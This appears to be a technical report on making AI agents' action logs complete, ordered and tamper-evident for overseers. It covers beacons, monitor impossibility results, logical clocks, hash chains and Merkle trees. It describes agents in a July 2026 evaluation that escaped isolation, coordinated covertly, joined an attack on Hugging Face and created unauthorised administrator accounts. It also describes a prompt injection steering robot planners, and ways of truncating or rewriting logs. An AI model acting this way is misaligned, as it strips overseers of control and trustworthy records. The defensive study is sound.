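Suppose the recorder sends a beacon every minute. The agent adds its note to the case record (entry 7) at 10:00:20 and deletes the summary file (entry 8) at 10:00:45. The overseer's position just after 10:01 depends on what has arrived:

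| Number in the 10:01 beacon | Entries held | What the overseer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 to 8 | The log is complete up to 10:01 |
| 8 | 1 to 7 | Entry 8 exists and is missing |
| 7 | 1 to 7 | The log is complete, and the recorder wrote nothing after entry 7 |
| No beacon | 1 to 7 | Nothing about the time since the last beacon |

In the second case, the collector can ask for entry 8 again. If the network also loses the 10:01 beacon, the 10:02 beacon will still carry the number 8 or higher, so the collector can detect the loss from any later beacon that arrives.

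FIX achieves a similar effect slightly differently. Each side sends a "heartbeat" message when it has sent nothing else for an agreed interval, and heartbeats are numbered in the same series as orders. If order 8 is lost and no other order follows, the next heartbeat is number 9, which reveals the gap.

### When the beacon doesn't arrive

A missing beacon is harder to interpret than a missing number. If every message takes at most five seconds and the clocks agree, then something has gone wrong if the 10:01 beacon hasn't arrived by 10:01:06. If there is no known limit on delay, the beacon may still be on its way, however long the overseer has waited. The overseer therefore has to choose a timeout based on an assumption about how slow the network can be.

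A short timeout finds failures sooner but raises more false alarms. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, studied this trade-off in 300 simulated robot missions with irregular stalls in communication. FIX handles the trade-off by adding a check before the connection is treated as lost. A program that receives nothing within the agreed interval sends a test request, and the other side must reply with a heartbeat that repeats the request's identifier. The standard's suggested wait for this reply is 1.2 to 2 intervals, or 36 to 60 seconds if heartbeats are due every 30 seconds. According to the standard, a faulty program may keep sending ordinary heartbeats. This is a good reason for an overseer to send occasional test requests even when beacons are arriving.

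The timeout clock has to run on the overseer's side. If the recorder raised the alarm, an attacker who cut off the recorder would cut off the alarm too. Checking that the harness is running can't replace a beacon, because an attacker can discard entry 8 on a link that otherwise works.

Beacons also stop arriving when an agent stops for ordinary reasons. Kekatos and colleagues prove that even a perfect detector of which machines are reachable can't distinguish a machine that has left from one that an attacker has silenced. They tested this with four robots, each assigned to observe one sector. In some missions a robot left and its sector went unobserved, while in others the robot kept observing but could not report.

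A monitor that counted a robot as departed after a long silence gave 24 false all-clears. A monitor that counted every silent robot as still present gave no false all-clears, but it left 27 monitoring steps undecided after a robot's departure had already settled the question. When robots reported joining and leaving as numbered events, both kinds of error fell to zero, and the monitor still returned "unknown" when a robot had actually been silenced.

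When the operator shuts an agent down, the recorder should write a numbered final entry and resend it as it would any other entry. If the overseer has that entry and every entry before it, later silence is expected.

### Why the answer must sometimes be "unknown"

Beacons reduce the number of cases in which the overseer is left guessing, but they can't eliminate them. Kekatos and colleagues prove this for a monitor, a program that checks incoming records against a rule. They define three properties that an overseer would like it to have:

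- A *sound* monitor never reports a violation that did not happen, and never gives an all-clear on supposedly complete evidence when a violation did happen.
- A *decisive* monitor never answers "unknown".
- An *available* monitor answers by every deadline.

If an attacker can suppress evidence, no monitor can have all three. The theorem applies to violations that a finite set of recorded events can prove and that further events can't disprove, where the proof needs events from at least two machines. Suppose the law firm forbids its agent to open the fee file and send email outside the firm on the same day. A recorder on the file server logs the files that the agent opens, and another on the mail gateway logs its emails. The proof compares two possible worlds:

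1. In world A, the agent opens the fee file and sends an email. An attacker discards everything that the gateway's recorder sends to the monitor.
2. In world B, the agent opens the fee file but sends no email. Again nothing arrives from the gateway's recorder.
3. The monitor holds the same evidence in both worlds: one entry for the fee file. Waiting doesn't help, because a message with no limit on its delay might still be on its way.
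4. When the deadline comes, the monitor must give the same answer in both worlds, since it has nothing with which to tell them apart.
5. "No violation" is false in world A, and "violation" is false in world B.

When no log entry arrives, the overseer's only safe conclusion is "unknown", because the agent may have done nothing or an attacker may have discarded the entry. A beacon from the gateway would distinguish these cases if it arrived, but an attacker who can discard the entry can also discard the beacon.

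A monitor that treated every silence as a violation would flag agents that had done nothing wrong. The definition of soundness therefore rules out false alarms as well as missed violations.

The proof rests on three assumptions, and a system that avoids one of them can escape the result:

- **There is no limit on delay.** If every message is certain to arrive within five seconds, then silence for longer shows that no message was sent. An attacker who can discard messages takes this certainty away. A missing beacon then reveals that something is wrong, but not what the agent did.
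- **The monitor has a deadline.** An investigator who needs only to be right eventually can wait for the missing records. An overseer who wants to stop an agent in the middle of a task can't.
- **The evidence is on more than one machine.** If one machine holds everything needed to judge the rule, a monitor on that machine doesn't depend on the network. This helps if the monitor can block the agent itself. If it only reports to a distant overseer, its report can disappear just as entry 8 did.

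Kekatos and colleagues also work out the minimum number of messages a monitor needs to justify an all-clear. If a machine that could have recorded part of a violation sends nothing during some period, the monitor can't rule out a violation in that period, so it needs at least one message from each such machine per period. One beacon is enough to account for all of a machine's entries because it gives the highest entry number. At the assumed 24 bytes per beacon, a machine sending one a minute would send about 35 kilobytes a day, before network overhead.

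### An all-clear with a date on it

A monitor can still be wrong for a short period before a timeout expires. Suppose the gateway's recorder goes silent at 10:01:10 and the timeout expires at 10:02:05. At 10:01:50 there is no gap in the numbers and no beacon is overdue, so a monitor that reports on the present moment will give an all-clear without enough evidence.

Kekatos and colleagues avoid this by dating each verdict to the latest time covered by every machine's beacons. If the gateway's newest beacon is from 10:01 and the file server's is from 10:03, and no entries are missing, the monitor can report no violation up to 10:01. With beacons every minute and a maximum delay of five seconds, such a verdict is normally no more than 65 seconds old. If an attacker blocks the gateway, the verdict still holds for the period up to 10:01 but becomes less useful as time passes.

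Kekatos and colleagues tested this in experiments with a destroyed relay. In all 24 runs in which the monitor gave verdicts about the present, it issued at least one false all-clear, even when the robots numbered their own events. It issued none in the 12 runs with dated verdicts, but those verdicts lagged 4.3 monitoring steps behind on average. The researchers had previously treated the robots' own numbering as sufficient, but changed their minds after these measurements.

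### False all-clears in the robot swarm

The main test of the whole design uses the same simulated swarm of three aerial robots and one ground robot. An attacker plants a note in the intelligence the robots retrieve, telling them to split up the work of collecting information about a protected site. The language models that plan the robots' missions follow the note. One robot collects coordinates, another takes images, a third records communications equipment and the fourth maps access routes. Each task is permitted on its own, but the mission's rules forbid assembling the complete set.

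The robots also exceed a joint limit on radio transmissions, and one enters a sensitive zone without permission, making three violations in all. The experimenters ran the mission without faults, then with one important event dropped, and then with one robot jammed, which gave nine chances to detect a violation.

Checks on each robot separately missed all nine, because no robot broke a rule by itself. A "best-effort" central monitor, which combined the reports that arrived but could not detect missing ones, found six and gave false all-clears for the other three. The dropped event was the report of the images, and without it the set looked incomplete. Jamming a robot hid part of the set and made the swarm's transmissions appear to be within the limit.

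The full protocol gave no false all-clears, but it found only the same six violations as the best-effort monitor. It returned "unknown" for the other three, so a commander would know not to rely on those results.

Kekatos and colleagues then removed the protocol's two main mechanisms one at a time:

| Monitor | False all-clears with one event dropped | False all-clears with one robot jammed |
|---|---|---|
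| Best-effort central monitor | 1 | 2 |
| Full protocol | 0 | 0 |
| Protocol without gap detection | 1 | 0 |
| Protocol without the monitor's own clock | 0 | 2 |

Each mechanism prevented only one of the two kinds of error, so an overseer who only numbers entries or only sets a timeout is still exposed to the other.

Another experiment varied what the robots sent. Each robot produced four events per reporting period, and the experimenters counted each event report as 96 bytes.

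| What each robot sent | Bytes per period | False all-clears | "Unknown" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All event reports and a beacon | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| Half the event reports and a beacon | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| A beacon only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| All event reports but no beacon | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Leaving out the beacon cut traffic by less than 7% and produced 25 false all-clears. In the run with a dropped event, that event was the robot's last, so there was no later number to reveal the gap, as with entry 8. Leaving out event reports never caused a false all-clear, but it made the monitor useless for finding violations, because the beacon showed only that evidence was missing, not what it contained.

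The swarm had only four robots, and most of these runs simulated the timing of messages. In a larger test, Kekatos and colleagues randomly dropped one important event from each of 500 randomised missions. The best-effort monitor wrongly cleared every mission, and the full protocol cleared none. But the full protocol's result follows from the proofs, provided that the robots number their events honestly and their timestamps never run backwards. The experiments built in both conditions, so they are better evidence that the software follows the design than that a real agent's recorder would meet those conditions.

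### What if overseers ignore "unknown"?

An overseer's monitoring tool needs at least three possible results: "violation", "no violation" and "unknown". A tool with only the first two has to show one of them when evidence is missing, and most will show "no violation" because they have received no record of one.

Overseers may stop paying attention to "unknown" warnings if they appear too often. Even with every report and beacon switched on, the swarm's monitor returned "unknown" at 26 of 69 steps (38%). That rate is higher than an overseer should expect on an ordinary day, because two of the three runs contained a deliberate fault. Still, an office network with frequent short outages could produce many "unknown" verdicts, and an attacker could deliberately cause more until the overseer got used to them. The experiments involved no human overseers, so they didn't test how people would react.

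The objection is serious, but it doesn't justify removing the third answer. An overseer who reads every "unknown" as an all-clear is no better off than one using the best-effort monitor, and would have accepted the same three false all-clears. But a tool that reports "unknown" as green misleads everyone who uses it, and even a careful user can't see that the answer was "unknown".

Reducing unnecessary "unknown" verdicts makes more sense. Final entries prevent them when an agent has simply finished. Dated verdicts also help, because "no violation up to 10:01" is more useful than "unknown" when only the 10:02 beacon hasn't arrived yet. A longer timeout will prevent some false alarms on a slow network, but the overseer will notice real failures later.

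The tool can also show why it is uncertain. Kekatos and colleagues attach a separate label to each verdict that distinguishes entries that arrived out of order, entries that are missing and machines that have gone silent. These problems call for different responses. A missing entry 8 will often arrive within seconds when the recorder resends it, so the overseer needs to act only if it doesn't. But somebody needs to investigate a recorder that has been silent for ten minutes, whether the cause is a broken cable or an attacker, because its agent may still have access to the firm's email.

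## How is order established when several agents or tools act at once?

Sequence numbers put one recorder's entries in order, but they can't show whether entry 5 in one agent's log came before entry 5 in another's. Suppose the law firm now runs two agents on separate machines. A drafting agent writes the summary of the contract and tells a mailing agent when the summary is ready. The mailing agent reads it and sends it out. Each agent has its own recorder, and both recorders report to the same collector.

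The overseer wants the entries in the order in which the actions happened. Recorders may write them in a different order, because many record a tool call only when it finishes, so a slow call can appear after a quick one that started later. The entries may then reach the collector in yet another order. Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) describes a process that sends a request to a central scheduler and then a message to a second process, whose own request reaches the scheduler first. Similarly, the entry for reading a summary can reach the collector before the entry for writing it, even if no entries are lost.

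### How timestamps can put a read before a write

Sorting by timestamp works only if the clocks agree closely enough. Suppose the mailing agent's clock is 200 milliseconds (ms) slow. The table gives times in milliseconds after 10:00:00.

| Event | Real time | Timestamp in the log |
|---|---|---|
| D1: the drafting agent opens the contract | 300 | 300 |
| M1: the mailing agent opens the fee file | 450 | 250 |
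| D2: the drafting agent writes the summary | 500 | 500 |
| D3: the drafting agent messages the mailing agent | 540 | 540 |
| M2: the mailing agent receives the message | 580 | 380 |
| M3: the mailing agent reads the summary | 620 | 420 |

Sorted by timestamp, the log runs M1, D1, M2, M3, D2, D3. The mailing agent seems to read the summary 80 ms before the drafting agent writes it, so an overseer might conclude that the mailing agent read and sent an older version.

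In this log, the message appears to arrive 160 ms before the drafting agent sends it, which is impossible, so the clocks must differ by at least 160 ms. Without the entries for the message, nothing in the log would look wrong.

Synchronising the clocks reduces the difference between them but doesn't remove it. If two clocks may differ by up to 200 ms, their timestamps can only order events more than 200 ms apart. Kekatos and colleagues' robot monitor has the same limit, so its guarantees exclude any rule that depends on the order of steps closer together than the possible clock error. The monitor marks its verdict as degraded when the timestamp order differs from the order in which a coordinator received the events.

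### Lamport's logical clocks

Lamport's solution was to define order without using time. One event "happened before" another if it came earlier in the same process, or if it is the sending of a message and the other is its receipt. The relation also carries through chains of events, so the write (D2) happened before the read (M3) because the message connects them. Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other, even if they occurred at different times. The mailing agent opened the fee file 50 ms before the drafting agent wrote the summary, but the two events are concurrent because no message from the mailing agent had reached the drafting agent.

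A logical clock is a counter that respects this relation. In its usual form, it has three rules:

1. A recorder adds one to its counter before each event and gives the event that number.
2. Each message carries the number of the event that sent it.
3. When a message arrives, the receiver takes the larger of its own counter and the message's number, and adds one.

The drafting agent's events get the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The mailing agent opens the fee file at count 1. When the message numbered 3 arrives, the mailing agent's counter jumps to 4, and the agent reads the summary at count 5. The write now has a lower number than the read, although the two machines' clocks still disagree.

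If one event happened before another, it has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't always mean that an event happened before another. Lamport shows why it can't. Opening the fee file (M1) is concurrent with both D1 and D2. If a lower number always meant "happened before", concurrent events would need equal numbers. M1 would then have to share a number with both D1 and D2, which is impossible because D2 must have a higher number than D1.

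The numbers 2 and 5 therefore show that the read didn't influence the write, but they don't prove that the write came first. The numbering could also mislead an overseer into suspecting that the summary contains information about the firm's fees, because the fee file is numbered 1 and the summary 2, but nothing in the record supports that.

Lamport uses these numbers to put all the events in a single list, breaking ties with any fixed ranking of the processes. He points out that different clocks can give different lists, and that the events determine only the "happened before" relation.

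A collector also needs a way to determine when the list is final. Lamport's algorithm for sharing a resource has each process wait until it has received a higher-numbered message from every other process. A collector could do the same if beacons carried logical clock numbers. Once it had an unbroken stream from every recorder up to a number above 5, no entry numbered 5 or lower could still arrive. However, if any recorder went silent, the list would be delayed for everyone.

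### Vector clocks

A vector clock can identify concurrent events because it keeps a separate counter for each agent. Anderson (2007), in *The meaning of “time” in a distributed system*, dates the idea to Mattern's work in 1989. The update rules resemble Lamport's:

1. Before each event, a recorder adds one to its own agent's counter.
2. Each message carries the sender's whole list of counters.
3. When a message arrives, the receiver takes the larger value for each agent, and then adds one to its own agent's counter.

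In the example, the first number in each list counts the drafting agent's events and the second counts the mailing agent's:

| Event | Lamport number | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|
| D1: opens the contract | 1 | [1, 0] |
| M1: opens the fee file | 1 | [0, 1] |
| D2: writes the summary | 2 | [2, 0] |
| D3: sends the message | 3 | [3, 0] |
| M2: receives the message | 4 | [3, 2] |
| M3: reads the summary | 5 | [3, 3] |

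One event happened before another exactly when none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. Writing the summary is [2, 0] and the read is [3, 3], so the write happened before the read. Opening the fee file is [0, 1], so it and the write each have one counter higher than the other's. They are therefore concurrent, and the recorded messages give the overseer no reason to suspect a leak.

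A full vector has one counter per agent, so it gets long when there are many agents. With 1,200 agents and eight-byte counters, it takes 9,600 bytes. By comparison, Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes for an entire event in their recorder, which uses a single counter. Recorders can omit counters that are still zero, but this saves little once most agents have heard from one another, directly or indirectly.

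Both kinds of clock also depend on the recorders seeing every message. If the mailing agent finds the summary in a shared folder without being told about it, no message brings it the drafting agent's counters, and the write and the read look concurrent. To prevent this, the file server would have to store the counters with the file and pass them to whoever reads it. Even with every message recorded, "happened before" only means that one event could have influenced another. If an agent reads a hundred documents and then sends an email, the overseer has a hundred possible influences on that email to consider.

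### Tool calls that run in parallel

A single agent can cause the same problem. Suppose the model asks for three tool calls in one reply: look up the firm's rule on outside email, send the summary, and open a letter. If the calls finish in that order and the recorder logs them as they finish, the agent appears to have checked the rule before deciding to send the email. But the model requested the email before it had seen the rule, so the rule can't have influenced that decision.

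Bindschaedler and colleagues pass parallel calls through one writer, which numbers them as they finish. This gives every verifier the same list, but the order of two calls in it may show only which one the writer handled first. Each event can therefore carry an optional tag that identifies the group of calls it ran with. If several calls have the same tag, an overseer knows not to read anything into their order. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated test workloads, about 15% of events ran in groups of two or three.

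Start and finish times would show which calls overlapped, but not which calls the model requested together, because a harness may run those one after another. Each log entry should therefore also record which model reply requested the call, since only results from before that reply could have influenced the request.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents, its own numbered stream instead of putting all events in one list. A graph then connects events across channels with labelled links such as "wrote", "read" and "delegated". In the law firm's case, the graph would link the drafting agent to the summary and the summary to the mailing agent, even if the two agents exchanged no message.

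HANSARD is a proposed design that hasn't been built. Its graph could become unmanageably large because any text in an agent's context might have influenced everything the agent did afterwards. Sardianos and colleagues propose grouping the text by source and discarding unlikely links, such as those where the wording doesn't overlap. They treat the remaining links as leads. To claim that a document influenced an email, an investigator would have to rerun the agent without the document and compare the results, which may be impossible if the provider has since changed the model.

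A monitor that checks rules about sequence still needs a definite order of events. In the design by Kekatos and colleagues, the coordinator assigns its own numbers alongside the senders' numbers so that it can rank events from different senders.

### Linking one agent's log to another's

When one agent delegates a task to another in the design of Bindschaedler and colleagues, the second agent's log entry records which agent made the request, how much authority that agent passed on, and the hash of the parent entry in the requesting agent's log. Nobody can compute the hash of an entry that doesn't exist yet, so including it also proves that the parent entry came first, regardless of the timestamps. It doesn't prove the order of the actions themselves, because a recorder may write an entry long after the action.

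Hashes can also establish the order of the write and the read. The same recorder stores a hash of each source an agent retrieves. If the hash of what the mailing agent read matches the hash of the summary the drafting agent wrote, the read must have followed the write, unless an identical text already existed.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the delegation links on a simulated incident by asking whether an agent had delegated a destructive action. Following the link led to the one relevant event, while a text search for "delegation" returned all 13 delegation events in the log, and the investigator would have had to read each one. The researchers planted the failure and wrote the questions themselves, so the test shows that the links work but doesn't measure how much time they would save in a real investigation.

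A link from the second log to the first doesn't help if the second log never arrives. The requesting agent's recorder should therefore also write an entry that names the new task and the stream that will hold the task's entries. The overseer can then match requests to tasks. If a request has no matching task, a log may be missing or the task may never have started. If a task has no matching request, it may be unauthorised.

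### Agents that start or stop during the run

Suppose the drafting agent starts a helper at 10:05 to check the summary's figures. The helper has its own recorder and numbered stream, but the overseer's monitor uses a list made before the run began, which includes only the other two streams. If the helper's entries never arrive, those streams have no gap and no beacon is overdue, so the monitor can report that the log is complete even though it has no record of the helper's actions. If the entries do arrive, the collector may store them without anyone checking them.

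The list of streams has to come from the log. Whoever starts an agent should record the start in a stream that the overseer already checks, because the overseer can't learn about a new stream from its own entries if they are lost. If the entry for the helper's start goes missing, it leaves a gap in the drafting agent's numbers. When the entry does arrive, the monitor can check that the helper's first beacon follows within a set time and that beacons continue until it receives a final entry.

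In the swarm that Kekatos and colleagues tested, robots reported joining and leaving this way. In the same design, a robot that reconnects must also send everything it recorded while it was cut off, so that the monitor can resolve the verdicts it left at "unknown". When a new coordinator replaces a destroyed one, it has no record of what the old one received, so it marks the handover period as incomplete until the senders' own numbers fill it in.

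Vector clocks need this information too, since each new agent needs a counter. The rule for finalising a list of Lamport numbers also needs it. If the helper stops without a final entry, the collector will wait for it indefinitely, and if the collector has no record of the helper, it may finalise the list too soon.

### The records from July 2026

An incident in July 2026 showed how hard it is to reconstruct events among many agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the records available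 to three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI.

The researchers had two main sources. One was a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning.

At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, and found only three. OpenAI later ran a larger check and estimated the set's coverage at roughly 30%. It then searched for every transcript that mentioned the board's location and found 1,196. The messages had shown that most of the relevant transcripts were missing, much as a delegation entry can show that a helper is missing.

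METR reports gaps even in the full set of transcripts. Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset, and some ended early. The researchers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the action that created them and six only to a likely agent. They couldn't place the remaining one. METR estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of activity on the board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, and METR couldn't rule out that some agents had altered or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board.

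Shared and unexpected accounts can make it harder to establish who did what. According to OpenAI's technical report, many workloads had used one shared credential for the software repository that hosted the board, until the company removed it from new workloads in early July. If a log identifies users only by such a credential, overseers can't tell from it which agent took an action. On 20 July, OpenAI also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An overseer who checked only a list of accounts drawn up beforehand would have missed them.

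The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions, only approximate start and end times. OpenAI told the researchers that it couldn't reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. The researchers looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between by counting steps.

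To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The known times tended to cluster, so the test provides little evidence of the method's accuracy where known times are sparse.

The board received an average of about ten messages and files a minute, so timestamps that are off by even 12 seconds can't reliably show the order of neighbouring actions by different agents. For much of their account, the researchers instead traced messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them. Because a message must be written before it is read, this gives the order of those two actions even when both timestamps are wrong.

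## How do hash chains, Merkle trees and outside witnesses expose a changed log?

Some agents may have altered or deleted messages on the July 2026 board. Sequence numbers offer little protection against someone who can also renumber the remaining messages. Cryptography can expose a change to anyone who kept a short fingerprint of the original log, but it can't stop someone who controls the file from making the change.

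### Five ways to tamper with a hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Bindschaedler and colleagues write the rule like this, where *e*ᵢ is the whole of entry *i* and H is a hash function:

*e*ᵢ.prev = H(*e*ᵢ₋₁)

Entry 6 of the law firm's log therefore contains the hash of entry 5, which contains the hash of entry 4, and so on back to the start. The hash of entry 8, called the head of the chain, depends on every byte of all eight entries. To check the chain, a reader recomputes each entry's hash and compares it with the hash stored in the next entry.

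Suppose somebody with access to the file wants to hide the email. They have at least five options:

1. They edit entry 5 and change the recipient to a colleague. The hash of entry 5 changes and no longer matches the link in entry 6.
2. They delete entry 5. Entry 6 now follows entry 4, but its link still contains the hash of entry 5.
3. They swap entries 5 and 6. This breaks three links, because entries 5, 6 and 7 all now follow the wrong entry.
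4. They cut off entries 7 and 8 to hide the deletion of the summary. Every remaining link still matches, and the agent seems to have stopped after opening the fee file.
5. They edit entry 5 and recompute the rest of the chain. They put the new hash of entry 5 into entry 6, the new hash of entry 6 into entry 7, and so on. Every link matches again, and the work takes a computer less than a millisecond.

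The chain alone exposes the first three changes, but only because the editor didn't go on to recompute it. The other two need a key that the editor lacks or a copy of the latest hash that the editor can't reach:

| Change | Chain alone | Chain and a secret key | Chain and the hash of entry 8, held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit entry 5 | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Delete entry 5 | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
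| Swap entries 5 and 6 | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Cut off entries 7 and 8 | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed |
| Edit entry 5 and recompute | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed |

The third column applies when the recorder adds an authentication code to each entry. The last column depends on how recent the outside copy is. An overseer who holds only the hash of entry 4 can detect changes to the first four entries, but not to the email.

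Some logging tools for agents use only a hash chain by default. *Halo-record*, an August 2026 Help Net Security article, describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that writes each of an agent's tool calls, model calls and approvals as a line in a hash chain. An operator can delete a record and rebuild the chain, and the file will still pass verification.

### Keys that the recorder erases

A secret key is hard to keep from an intruder, because the recorder needs it on the same machine to write each new entry. Forward security limits the damage by changing the key continually and erasing the old ones. Bellare and Yee proposed it for audit logs in 1997, and Schneier and Kelsey published a similar scheme the following year. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, explain how the second scheme works. With the numbering adjusted to the law firm's log, it has four steps:

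1. Before the agent starts, the recorder and a trusted server agree on a secret key, *A*₁.
2. For the data *M*ᵢ in entry *i*, the recorder computes a chain value *Y*ᵢ = H(*M*ᵢ ‖ *Y*ᵢ₋₁), where ‖ means that the two are joined end to end.
3. It computes an authentication code *Z*ᵢ = MAC(*A*ᵢ, *Y*ᵢ) and stores it with the entry.
4. It computes the next key, *A*ᵢ₊₁ = F(*A*ᵢ), and erases *A*ᵢ. F is a one-way function, so nobody can work out an old key from a newer one.

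Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after entry 6. The only key left there is *A*₇. The intruder can change the recipient in entry 5 but can't compute a matching code, because that requires *A*₅. The server still has *A*₁, so it can derive every later key and find the mismatch.

Entries 7 and 8 remain unprotected because the intruder has *A*₇. Ma and Tsudik say such entries could be protected only if a remote server or trusted hardware helped renew the keys.

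Bellare and Yee's scheme changes the key once per period instead of once per entry. At the end of each period, the recorder writes a special entry stating how many entries the period contains. If a period lasts an hour, an intruder who breaks in near the end of one gets the key that protects the entries from most of the past hour.

These schemes work only if the recorder erases its keys. If a backup of the machine contains the first key, *A*₁, anyone who finds it can forge the whole log. A dishonest operator can keep *A*₁ and do the same. Forward security therefore protects an honest recorder's past entries from a later intruder, but it doesn't protect the overseer from a dishonest operator.

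### The truncation attack

An intruder who can't rewrite the old entries can still delete the most recent ones, which Ma and Tsudik call the truncation attack. If the intruder arrives after entry 6 and deletes entries 5 and 6, the codes on entries 1 to 4 remain valid. The intruder can't write a new entry 5, because *A*₅ no longer exists, so the log ends before the email. An overseer would notice only with outside evidence, such as a beacon that carries the number 6.

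Ma and Tsudik found a second weakness, which they call delayed detection. An auditor without the keys checks the chain values and then asks the server to verify only the last code. Suppose the intruder edits entry 5, recomputes the chain values, and uses *A*₇ and its successor to write entries 7 and 8. The code on entry 8 is valid, so the server approves it. The codes on entries 5 and 6 no longer match, but nobody finds out until the server receives the whole log and checks every code.

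Their remedy for truncation is to replace the separate codes with one running tag, which the recorder updates after each entry *L*ᵢ:

*μ*ᵢ = H(*μ*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ MAC(*A*ᵢ, *L*ᵢ))

The recorder then erases the previous tag, the individual code and the key. An intruder who arrives after entry 6 finds only *μ*₆ and *A*₇. To pass off the first four entries as the whole log, they would need *μ*₄, which they can't compute from *μ*₆. They must either keep all six entries intact or discard the tag and start again.

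An intruder can't start the log over either, because the recorder registered the log's first entry and keys with the server before the agent began. When the task ends, the recorder writes the final entry and then erases its last key, so an intruder who arrives later finds no key.

An auditor who shares the key for a tag could also forge it, so Ma and Tsudik's scheme keeps two tags with different keys, one for auditors and one for the server. An auditor could still deceive other auditors until the server checks the log. Another version prevents this with digital signatures.

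When a single tag covers the whole log, an investigator who wants to check one entry has to process all of them, and a failed check doesn't reveal which entry is wrong. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out both problems in *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging* and propose a signature scheme that can verify selected entries and still resists truncation.

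An operator can also use a backup to rewrite the log. Restoring a copy of the machine made after entry 4 recovers both *μ*₄ and *A*₅, which lets the operator write a different history from entry 5 on. Only a record outside the operator's control can show that the original entry 6 existed.

### How signed syslog finds missing and reordered entries

Besides the ordered hashes of earlier messages, each signed block in signed syslog contains these fields, among others:

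- a session number, which rises each time the signing program restarts
- a count of the blocks already sent in that session
- the number of the first message that the block covers
- the number of hashes in the block, up to 99

For the law firm's log, one block could record that it covers eight messages, starting at message 1. To check the log later, an auditor indexes every stored message by its hash and then works through the block's list of hashes. If the messages arrived in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5, 7, 8, the auditor can use the list to put them back in sequence. If no stored message matches the fifth hash, message 5 is missing from the authenticated log.

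A collector that checks messages as they arrive keeps a queue of hashes whose messages haven't come yet, which serves as a list of missing entries. If a whole block is lost, the collector can detect the gap from the block count and first message number in the next block to arrive. The signing program can also send each block several times to make a loss less likely.

Signed syslog has several limits that matter for an agent's log:

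- Entries have no signature until the next block. For logs that need quick checks, Kelsey and colleagues suggest sending a block within 30 seconds of the first message it covers.
- An operator may send different kinds of message to different collectors. If a collector receives hashes for all of them, it can't determine whether a missing message was lost or went elsewhere.
- A signing program that can't remember its session number has to use zero every time. If it restarts often, nobody may be able to verify the order of its messages.
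- The scheme doesn't change its key after each block, and most installations keep one key for a long time. An intruder who steals it can sign false blocks for earlier messages too.

### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a hash chain can take a lot of data, because the reader needs everything between that entry and the head. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives the example of a log with 80 million events. To prove that the log includes one randomly chosen event, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes of data, while the paper's design needs 3 kilobytes.

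The design builds on the Merkle tree. A program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. For eight entries the tree looks like this, where h56 is the hash of h5 and h6 together:

```
                        root
               ┌──────────┴──────────┐
             h1234                 h5678
          ┌────┴────┐           ┌────┴────┐
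         h12       h34         h56       h78
        ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐       ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐
        h1  h2    h3  h4      h5  h6    h7  h8
```

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* gives exact rules for such a tree. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Before hashing, the log software puts a byte with the value zero in front of each entry and a byte with the value one in front of each pair of hashes. This prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

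An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. Suppose the overseer holds the root and wants to check entry 5. The operator supplies the entry and three hashes: h6, h78 and h1234. The overseer then does the following:

1. Hash entry 5 to get h5.
2. Combine h5 with h6 to get h56.
3. Combine h56 with h78 to get h5678.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the root.

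In a Merkle tree of eight log entries, an overseer can check entry 5 by combining its hash with three others from the tree and comparing the result with a root hash recorded earlier. If the operator has since changed the recipient in entry 5, the two won't match. With SHA-256 the three hashes take up 96 bytes, and the overseer doesn't have to see the other seven entries, which is useful if they are confidential.

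Doubling the number of entries in a Merkle tree adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records an agent's actions in such a tree. In a log of 10,000 entries, its proofs were 14 hashes (448 bytes) long.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the overseer has checkpoints from when the log had six entries and when it had eight. The old root was the hash of h1234, which covers entries 1 to 4, and h56, which covers entries 5 and 6. The operator sends h1234, h56 and h78. The overseer hashes h1234 with h56 to recompute the old root, then hashes h1234 with the hash of h56 and h78 to recompute the new one. If somebody changed entry 5 between the two checkpoints, no value of h56 will produce both roots.

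A consistency proof for a log of *n* entries contains at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 4 for eight entries, 15 for 10,000 and 28 for 80 million.

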